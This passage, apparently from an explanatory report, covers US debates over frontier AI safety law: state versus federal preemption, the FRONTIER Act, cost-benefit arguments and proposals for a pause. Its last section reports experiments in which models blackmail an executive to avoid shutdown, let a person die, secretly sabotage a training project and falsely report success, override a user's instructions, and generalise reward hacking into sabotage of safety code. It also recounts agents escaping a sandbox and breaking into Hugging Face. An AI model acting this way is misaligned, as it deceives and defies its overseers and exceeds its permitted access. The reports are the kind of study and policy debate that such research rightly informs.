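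There is also more reason than before to think China might restrain itself. Since 2023 it has required companies to register most public chatbots with the state and assess their security, although the checks largely concern political content. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such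 an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

An essay is not binding, and Chinese officials would have a reason to encourage American caution even if they planned none of their own. A Chinese law that made a company delay or withdraw a dangerous model would be better evidence, preferably if outsiders could check that it had done so. But the statements are evidence against the claim that Beijing regards loss of control as a Western fantasy.

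### A lead in systems nobody controls

Advocates reply that there is no advantage in being first to build a system nobody can control. When OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes in July 2026, they broke into Hugging Face, which is based in New York, so the incident harmed an American company rather than China.

Opponents can accept this and still resist the law. American restraint would not stop a Chinese company from building the same system, and Americans would suffer if it escaped. If somebody is going to build it, opponents would prefer that a country with a free press and independent courts get there first. A country that is well ahead can also slow down at the most dangerous moment without losing its lead. Amodei similarly argues that keeping advanced chips from China would give democracies time to build AI more carefully.

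That last point can also support regulation. A lead makes AI safer only if developers use some of it to work on safety, and a company competing with three American rivals has little reason to slow down first. A law could make all four slow down together. Opponents might answer that no legislature could judge the right time to require this, an objection that draws on Hayek's point about what regulators can know.

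People who agree about China can still disagree about a law because they weigh its effects differently. Suppose a rule would cut the chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe by 1 percentage point and raise the chance of China overtaking the United States by 10 points. The rule is worth having only if the catastrophe would be more than ten times as bad as being overtaken. If the rule cut the risk by only 0.01 points, the catastrophe would have to be more than a thousand times as bad. Nobody can measure these numbers confidently, but the example suggests that the China argument is much stronger against a rule that causes long delays and prevents little harm than against a cheap rule for reporting incidents.

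### Why companies want one national law

A company can't easily train a different frontier model for each state, so the strictest state may end up setting the rule for the whole country, even though voters in the other 49 states have no say. A developer must also keep track of every state's definitions, forms and deadlines, and the reporting deadlines in California and New York already differ.

Fifty states would also struggle to find enough people who can evaluate a frontier model. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who works mainly on the dangers of advanced AI, points to Illinois, where developers will choose and pay their own auditors and the state law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules. He expects auditors to compete by being lenient. In California, he writes, Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework, and the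 state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

The federal government also has resources no state can match. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, expertise in cyber and other weapons, and secure computing.

So far, though, the patchwork is mostly a prediction. Bullock calls the transparency provisions in the California, New York and Illinois laws substantially identical, and a developer that reports everything within 72 hours will usually meet all three ordinary deadlines. The June draft of the House bill copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. Opponents can fairly answer that the number of state laws is growing and Illinois has already added an audit requirement the others lack.

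### Floors, ceilings and the federal attempts

A federal law can set either a floor or a ceiling for state laws. If it sets a floor, every developer must meet the federal standard, and states may demand more. If it sets a ceiling, the federal standard replaces state laws, including stronger ones. Most of the fight over preemption is about this choice. The table lists the main federal attempts since December 2025.

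| Attempt | What it would require of large developers | Would stronger state laws survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Nothing | Yes, unless courts strike them down |
| Great American AI Act, draft, June 2026 | Safety framework, incident reports, audits and assessment by licensed outsiders | No, if they regulate model development; the bar lasts three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar duties, heaviest for the biggest companies, plus obedience to emergency orders | No, if they cover risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports |
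| Senate draft, reported September 2026 | Design to prevent catastrophic risks; government may block a release | Apparently not, but no text was public |
| FRONTIER Act, revised summary, November 2026 | Access for evaluators inside the labs, reports of near misses, corrective orders | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act, outline, November 2026 | Safety framework, incident reports and outside checks, with emergency powers for government | Yes |

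In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trahan writes that the White House then tried and failed to add the ban to a defence bill. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money.

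A president can't repeal a state law by order, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has argued at every stage. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out his objections. But pressure can lead a state to change its own law. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it with a milder one in May 2026, before any judge had ruled. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason, since Colorado businesses had complained about the law for two years.

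### What the House bills would do

The Great American AI Act was the first serious offer to impose federal duties on AI developers in exchange for preempting state laws. Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page draft on June 4, 2026. It covered developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and allowed fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its main addition was a system of government-licensed private assessors who would judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the federal AI testing centre, which then received $15 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. State attorneys general could help enforce the law.

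In return, states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois safety laws, but Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

Bullock thinks the wording would reach much further than those three laws, because courts tend to look at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law requiring chatbot companies to protect children if the companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. He also says the draft would almost certainly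 displace a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, was much narrower. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents. A company that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million in revenue over three years must publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A company with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue must also hire a licensed assessor. The spending test brings in some young companies that SB 53 mostly leaves out, but a company that had raised billions and sold almost nothing would still avoid the upper tiers.

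Unlike SB 53, the bill counts any loss of control of a model as a critical incident, even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. The reporting deadline fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours.

The bill's safety standard is less strict than it sounds. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) treats precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A very useful model could therefore pass despite a substantial risk. Assessors would also have to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, which Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can do reliably.

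In an emergency, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A first order would last up to 45 days and a later one up to 90, with renewals if the secretary again found imminent danger. Violations could cost $10 million a day. A developer could demand a hearing within the department, but could bring only constitutional claims in court until the secretary issued a final order. This would worry anyone who fears political favouritism. But the bill would make these orders the federal government's only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could no longer stretch export law for that purpose.

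States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, and this bar had no expiry date. States would keep their laws on children's safety, civil rights and the use of AI by businesses. A state might be able to argue from the word "new" that its existing law survives, but according to the summary, the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one in SB 1047, is not clearly covered by any of the three subjects, so a state might still be able to pass one.

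Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, called the bill the most promising proposal so far because it leaves technical standards to the licensed assessors. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia wanted to add rules on containing models and pushed for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

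### The Senate draft and the turn towards a floor

The Senate was discussing a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report that the majority leader John Thune, his fellow Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

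After Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, the House proposals moved towards a federal minimum standard. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with what she calls "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The revised bill would put independent evaluators inside the largest labs, require reports of near misses, and let the government order a specific fix or pause a model when a developer fails to reduce catastrophic risk adequately.

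Deciding which laws are more protective could be difficult. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours but only after an injury, while federal law allows 72 hours but covers every loss of control. Developers would probably obey both until a court decided which was more protective, and preemption is supposed to end that kind of duplication.

The SAFE AI Act, whose outline appeared on the same day, takes a similar approach. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, want safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. Support for state power comes from both parties. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves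 room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

### What advocates would trade

Bullock would give up the state safety laws for a good federal one. He thinks serious AI regulation will eventually have to come from the federal government, and that an agency needs years to hire experts and learn the work, so Congress should start now. He expects more improvised decisions like the one on Fable 5 if there is no law. He would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules on audits, disclosure and incidents only by enacting stronger rules on the same subjects. He predicts that most of the AI safety community would support that trade or at least not oppose it.

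He still thought the June draft would do more harm than good, mainly because of the state laws it would prevent. As AI becomes more capable, states might pass rules in 2027 or 2028 that nobody could have passed in 2026. States have also found it much easier to legislate than Congress has. A ceiling could leave the country with a reasonable 2026 law and no practical way to improve it.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake". His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The group does want federal regulation. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government itself should at first check developers' safety, because no market of independent private assessors exists yet.

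Enforcement may matter more than the law's wording. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, and under the FRONTIER Act his department would license the assessors and issue the emergency orders. If the department did little, a ceiling would stop states from passing stronger rules of their own. Letting state attorneys general enforce the federal law helps somewhat, but they could not improve poor federal rules. A floor would let states pass stronger rules, but it would give the industry much less of what it wants from a federal law.

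### Where the bills stand

None of the bills has become law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects the new Congress to pass a stronger bill within months, with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption.

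Democrats will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Hashim's count the day after the election gave Democrats at most 56 seats there and 261 in the House. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the veto gives Congress a reason to choose light-touch rules. Hashim thinks Trump might sign something stronger than he would have a year ago, partly because AI companies are softening their opposition.

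Preemption is an obvious thing to bargain over, since Trump has wanted it for more than a year and Democrats now have less need to give it to him. Meanwhile, Trahan writes, California will soon certify independent evaluators and New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act. The longer Congress and the president disagree, the more state laws companies will have to follow, which gives the industry a reason to accept stricter federal duties than it would like.

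## The case for legislating before the danger is proved

If Congress passes a frontier safety law in 2027, it will be trying to prevent a kind of disaster that has never happened. The agents that broke into Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Advocates therefore have to explain why companies should pay now to prevent something much worse that may never happen.

### Why advocates do not want to wait

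People accept dangers they choose more readily than dangers others impose on them. A climber may risk her life on a mountain, but people who live near a chemical plant expect a say in how its owners run it. Advocates think frontier AI is more like the plant. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the experiment that led to the break-in. If a far more capable system escaped, many of its victims might never have used AI.

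The threat of lawsuits gives companies some reason to be careful, but a company can't pay out more than it owns. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $2 trillion of damage, its shareholders would lose at most $500 billion and the public would bear the rest. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability for careless companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises much else in Amodei's position but agrees that liability alone is not enough.

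Competition can also make companies less careful than they would like to be. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year, and each could spend three extra months making its next model safer. A developer that waits alone loses $2 billion of sales to its rival. If both wait, or neither does, each keeps its $10 billion. Each developer earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush. The public then bears more risk, and neither company gains. If a law made both wait, neither would lose market share to the other.

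Real companies sometimes wait anyway. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called this delay substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also believes good behaviour can spread through competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice. But he also thinks there is real commercial pressure to cut corners, and a developer that doesn't care about such recruits can ignore the competition for them.

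Voluntary promises have the same gap. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". A company that breaks a voluntary promise may be embarrassed, but companies that never made the promise don't face even that. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices, and that the least responsible ones lobby hardest against regulation.

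Waiting for proof could also take too long because lawmaking is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. By contrast, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is a guess, but the argument about timing requires only that AI changes much faster than the law. Opponents can reply that legislatures would also be slow to repair a bad law.

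### When a law is worth its cost

A simple rule captures most of the disagreement. A law is worth having if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of a disaster without the law, *r* is the share of that probability the law removes, *H* is the harm the disaster would do, and *C* is the cost of the law.

Suppose the disaster would do $2 trillion of damage and the period is ten years. A disclosure law removes 1% of the risk. It costs each of six developers $5 million a year and the state about $3 million a year, or $330 million in total over the decade. A rule requiring approval before release removes 30% of the risk, but it delays one major model from each developer by three months every year. If each delay costs $500 million, as in the earlier example, the total over the decade is $30 billion. All these numbers are illustrative.

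| | Disclosure law | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over ten years | $0.33 billion | $30 billion |
| Expected benefit if the chance of disaster is 10% | $2 billion | $60 billion |
| Expected benefit if the chance is 0.1% | $0.02 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Chance of disaster at which the law breaks even | 1.65% | 5% |

A legislator who puts the risk at 10% should vote for either the disclosure law or the approval law. One who puts it at 3% should support disclosure and oppose approval. One who puts it at 0.1% should vote against both, because even disclosure, the cheaper law, costs more than 16 times its expected benefit. These legislators can agree on every other number, and none of them has to be greedy or reckless.

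People can also disagree about *r*. Someone who fears loss of control but thinks published frameworks are useless has set *r* at zero, so she will vote the same way whatever the value of *p*. Advocates who answer her with more evidence of danger are arguing about *p* when they need to address *r*.

The rule also doesn't account for who pays. The companies and their customers bear most of *C*, while everyone shares the benefit of avoiding *H*. A law can satisfy the rule and still make people pay for something they think does nothing for them, which is one reason to expect them to oppose it.

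### Tiny probabilities and harmful laws

The rule goes wrong when the harm is large enough, because an advocate could then use it to defend almost any law, however weak the evidence. American transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that value, the deaths of all eight billion people would be a loss of about $104,000 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of such a loss would justify the disclosure law three times over, and would just about justify the approval rule.

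Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises a man a fantastic reward for his wallet. The man is almost sure the mugger is lying, but the mugger can always promise a reward large enough to outweigh his doubt.

One answer is that tiny probabilities can support either side. There may also be a one-in-a-million chance that a model delayed by the approval rule would have stopped a pandemic that kills everyone. Nobody can measure either probability, so multiplying each by an enormous harm can't settle whether to adopt the rule.

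Many advocates also don't think the probability is tiny. For someone who shares Hubinger's view that the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10%, a safety law is closer to ordinary insurance. People insure houses that have well under a 1% chance of burning down in a given year. But advocates don't have an insurer's records of past losses, so they need other evidence that the risk is not negligible, and whether laboratory experiments provide it is much disputed.

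In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks advocates worry far too much about overregulating AI. She writes that "the stakes of overregulation are minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating". She also thinks that if society paused AI for a while, it would be unlikely to abandon such a useful technology for very long. She compares the fear of overregulation to that of a burning man who refuses water in case he can never get warm again.

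Her argument works if the worst a mistaken law can do is slow AI down. But a law could also raise the risk, which would make *r* negative. It might move safety researchers from useful work to paperwork. A strict rule on releases might lead developers to use their best models only inside the company, where outsiders see less. A pause could let unused chips pile up, so that AI would advance suddenly when training resumed. Even PauseAI (2024), which campaigns for a pause, warns that it could backfire if governments handled it badly.

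If a law raised the risk by a twentieth, a legislator who puts the risk at 10% would estimate the law's expected harm at $10 billion, while one who puts it at 0.1% would estimate only $100 million. People who take the danger most seriously therefore have the most reason to care whether a bill is well drafted.

### What disclosure is worth as information

The table counts only the risk that the disclosure law removes directly. The law may be worth more for the information it gives legislators. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that AI poses a 10% risk of the $2 trillion disaster, and a 70% chance that it poses none. Her overall estimate is 3%, so without further information she would vote against the approval rule.

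If developers' reports revealed the truth, she would pass the rule in the dangerous case, for a net gain of $30 billion, and reject it in the safe case. The dangerous case has a 30% probability, so the information is worth $9 billion. Even if the reports had only a one-in-ten chance of settling the question, they would be worth $900 million, nearly three times what the disclosure law costs.

An opponent of regulation could gain just as much. A legislator who began with an estimate of 6% would pass the approval rule, but reports showing no danger could change her mind and save the companies $30 billion. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Amodei as saying that the search for evidence must be honest enough that it "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger".

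That depends on what companies have to report. If a developer reports three escapes, readers can't tell whether that is a lot unless they know how many hours its agents ran. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) asks for a risk report every six months that would let the public reach a similar conclusion to someone who had seen everything. But, like California's law, the framework would let many harmless escapes go unreported, and those are the best evidence anyone is likely to get before a disaster.

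### Transparency first

In January 2026 Amodei thought legislation should start with a disclosure law. He did not know whether autonomy risk would prove serious, and he rejected the argument that training inevitably makes AI systems seek power, calling it a vague claim about incentives that people had mistaken for proof. But he thought the danger credible enough for Anthropic to accept significant costs.

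Amodei was more hesitant about imposing costs on others. Many of those who would have to pay did not believe in autonomy risk, or did not expect AI to become powerful enough to be a threat. Amodei thought they were mistaken, but wanted advocates to be "pragmatic about the amount of opposition we expect to see". Overly prescriptive rules might make safety laws look silly and cause a backlash. Disclosure would show how likely and how severe the risks were, and legislators could then write narrow rules against the ones that turned out to be real. He wrote that the rules should be strong if the evidence became truly strong.

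The history of state laws gave him some support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones close to industry practice had become law. This is good evidence of what legislatures would pass at the time, but much weaker evidence of what would keep people safe, since a rule may be easy to pass because it changes very little.

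Amodei later conceded something similar, writing in June that disclosure laws, chip export controls and the collection of data on jobs "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible."

### Outside testing and power to block

In his June essay, Amodei called for binding rules because, he wrote, the risks were now "clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. This was strong evidence about hacking but weaker evidence about autonomy, which he still described as a danger that might soon follow. A sceptic could have accepted everything he wrote about Mythos and still thought that disclosure was enough to address the risk of losing control of AI.

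Anthropic's framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each would regularly hire an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of whether the company had understated its risks. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

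The framework is looser than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design, but the framework doesn't require a certificate before each model is released. Instead, an agency could act after certain violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding that a company's released models posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the company, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

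Anthropic also suggests ways to limit this power. The agency might have to persuade a court before imposing a penalty, and might have to rely on evaluators' findings rather than its own view of the risk. Even so, the proposal goes further than OpenAI's, which was published eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. The bill Anthropic drafted for Congress in the autumn was narrower than the company's framework because it required the danger to be imminent as well as foreseeable.

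The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5, issued two days after Amodei's essay appeared, showed how officials can use the power to block models without such limits. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic also had to disable a second model, Mythos 5. The company said there had been a misunderstanding and, according to LBC, a British broadcaster, that the same standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Opponents can fairly cite the order as a warning about giving officials such power. Anthropic can answer that a proper law would have required the government to show its evidence first.

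People who prefer disclosure can also object that nobody is ready to do the testing. Anthropic itself writes that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. A government that blocks models based on immature tests will sometimes block safe models and approve dangerous ones.

Those who want a halt object instead that testing a model before release may be too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own experiment, so a power to block releases would not have stopped them. PauseAI wants to require government approval for large training runs as well as releases, and warns against relying entirely on tests.

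Amodei has moved some way towards this view. In September he wrote that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how badly agents could behave. In November he proposed legislation with a speed limit to keep AI from improving itself without human guidance. As a small first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He also wants the American government to have the power to pause advanced AI development, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026).

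He still calls a general stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned very little from the models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models about what goes wrong, so he thinks an extra year or two would now be useful.

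Mowshowitz finds this inadequate. Anthropic hopes to lead other companies towards safer practices by being at the front of the field, but its position there also pushes them to build superintelligence faster. If even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, as Mowshowitz believes, spreading them does little to make up for the extra speed.

### A halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has worked on AI risk since the 2000s, thinks the most likely result of building superhuman AI with current methods is catastrophe. Someone who believes that would see little value in a law that removes 1% of the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes that the United States and China halt dangerous advances by treaty, while people keep access to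 today's safe applications.

The treaty described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitor runs above 10²². OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, used more than 10²⁵ operations, and about 30 models had exceeded that number by 2025. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, since these would let developers do more with the permitted computing power.

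Inspectors can't easily find software, so the treaty relies on controlling chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (very roughly $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. This limit fits the ban on training fairly well, because 16 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

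Beyond inspections, a country could respond to a secret superintelligence project with sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyberattacks or military strikes. MIRI does not expect governments to agree to all this at once, so it suggests that the two countries begin by tracking chips, sharing information and promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure.

PauseAI takes a similar demand to a wider public. Its 2024 proposal would ban training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers could guarantee their safety, and would put an international agency in charge of approvals. The group argues that individual countries should pause now, but that the world needs a treaty because no country will accept a long disadvantage alone. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, two of the group's leaders, da Rui and Fournes,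 describe the pause as a means to an end and say they would support a better policy if one emerged. They chose it partly because they think a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand" and a long list of policies is hard to rally behind. People disagree about whether such a large demand helps or hurts more modest bills.

Under the expected-cost rule, the case for the halt depends heavily on the risk of extinction. Suppose the halt cost the world $1 trillion a year for ten years and removed half the risk. If the worst possible disaster did $2 trillion of damage, the halt would not be worth its $10 trillion cost even if the disaster were certain. If the disaster would kill everyone, a probability of about one in 5,000 would be enough to justify the halt, using the transport officials' value for a life. People who want a halt and people who think it absurd may therefore be imagining different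 disasters.

They also disagree about whether a halt would work. Amodei argued in January that the method for building powerful AI is too simple to suppress, and that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped, because nobody could enforce an agreement. MIRI replies that enforcement is possible because the chips are hard to make and easy to count. Da Rui and Fournes add that people who believe a pause is impossible never try for one, which helps make it impossible. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* sides with Amodei on this point. It argues that knowledge of AI has already spread too widely for any one regulator to control, and that governments should concentrate on the most dangerous uses.

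Supporters of a halt disagree about whether a company should stop without waiting for a treaty. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes a campaign focused on getting companies to stop alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a compromise in which a company stops training more capable models, moves its researchers to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its rivals don't follow. In the example of the two developers, the one that stopped would lose some sales while it waited, but it would find out whether the other had been rushing only in response to it.

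## Whether the evidence shows that AI systems act against instructions

Advocates cite laboratory experiments and, since the summer of 2026, a few real break-ins to argue that autonomy risk is more than a remote possibility. These show that AI systems sometimes break rules to complete a task. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how much worse it could get.

### Blackmail at an imaginary company

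The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the main scenario. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's leading model, monitored email at a fictional company, Summit Bridge. The emails showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. In many runs, the model threatened to expose the affair if he went ahead.

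Anthropic also tried the scenario on other companies' models. When they faced both replacement and a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's plans, leading models chose blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs, according to VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives*. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was dying in a server room and the model could cancel the emergency call. Fortune (2025) reported that most models took actions that led to his death. Models misbehaved less often when explicitly told not to endanger people or exploit personal information, but some still did.

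An employer can't use these percentages to estimate how often an AI assistant would blackmail someone in a real office, because the researchers had left the model almost no other way to avoid replacement.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports tests of newer models in new scenarios. In one, an AI agent works on a fictional Google DeepMind project to remove certain patterns from a model's internal workings. The project's files show that the agent has objected out of concern for the model's welfare and that the project leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11 of them. In one run, it made the training job do nothing useful, reported success, and admitted the change only when the leader asked pointed questions.

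Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of its 20 runs, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs combined. But most of those ten interfered openly in at least a quarter of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20. Because 20 runs is a small sample, a model that never interfered secretly could still have a true rate as high as 16%. The researchers also searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and refined this one using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the results don't rank the models fairly.

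The same model can fail in opposite ways. In one run of another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a fictional company founder hide from his investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In a different run, it warned the investors without his knowledge after he had told it to stop acting. The first failure is misuse, and the second is closer to autonomy risk. A developer who trains a model to resist dishonest users also has to avoid teaching it to overrule users who are honest.

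### Models that learn to cheat

Blackmail scenarios reveal little about where bad behaviour comes from. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied one possible source, reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real Anthropic environments where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other tests. In one, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research in 12% of runs.

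When the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in training, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear. In *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*, Amodei argues that a model that is told not to cheat and does so anyway concludes that it must be a "bad person". The cause may not involve any such self-judgement. In the text that models learn from, people who defy one instruction often go on to defy others, and the training may have strengthened that pattern.

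*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a milder result. A model that learned to cheat through trial and error alone sometimes found new cheats in unfamiliar settings, but it did not become broadly misaligned. Learning to cheat therefore doesn't always lead to worse behaviour elsewhere, and researchers don't yet know when it will.

In August 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* described a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. According to the paper, the model attacked a simulated copy of Hugging Face to get the answers to its task, which it had never done before that training. Ordinary alignment tests gave little sign that anything was wrong with it.

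### Whom a model tries to please

A model can behave well because it has learned what its developers want, or because it has learned what earns a high score. Developers usually can't tell which, because during training both lead to the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

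Researchers took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader (the program that scores answers in training) rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then received a programming job and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which they needed to finish the job. If the model aimed only to satisfy the grader, the first copy would break its promise and the second would keep it.

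The researchers tried this on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from the same training run.

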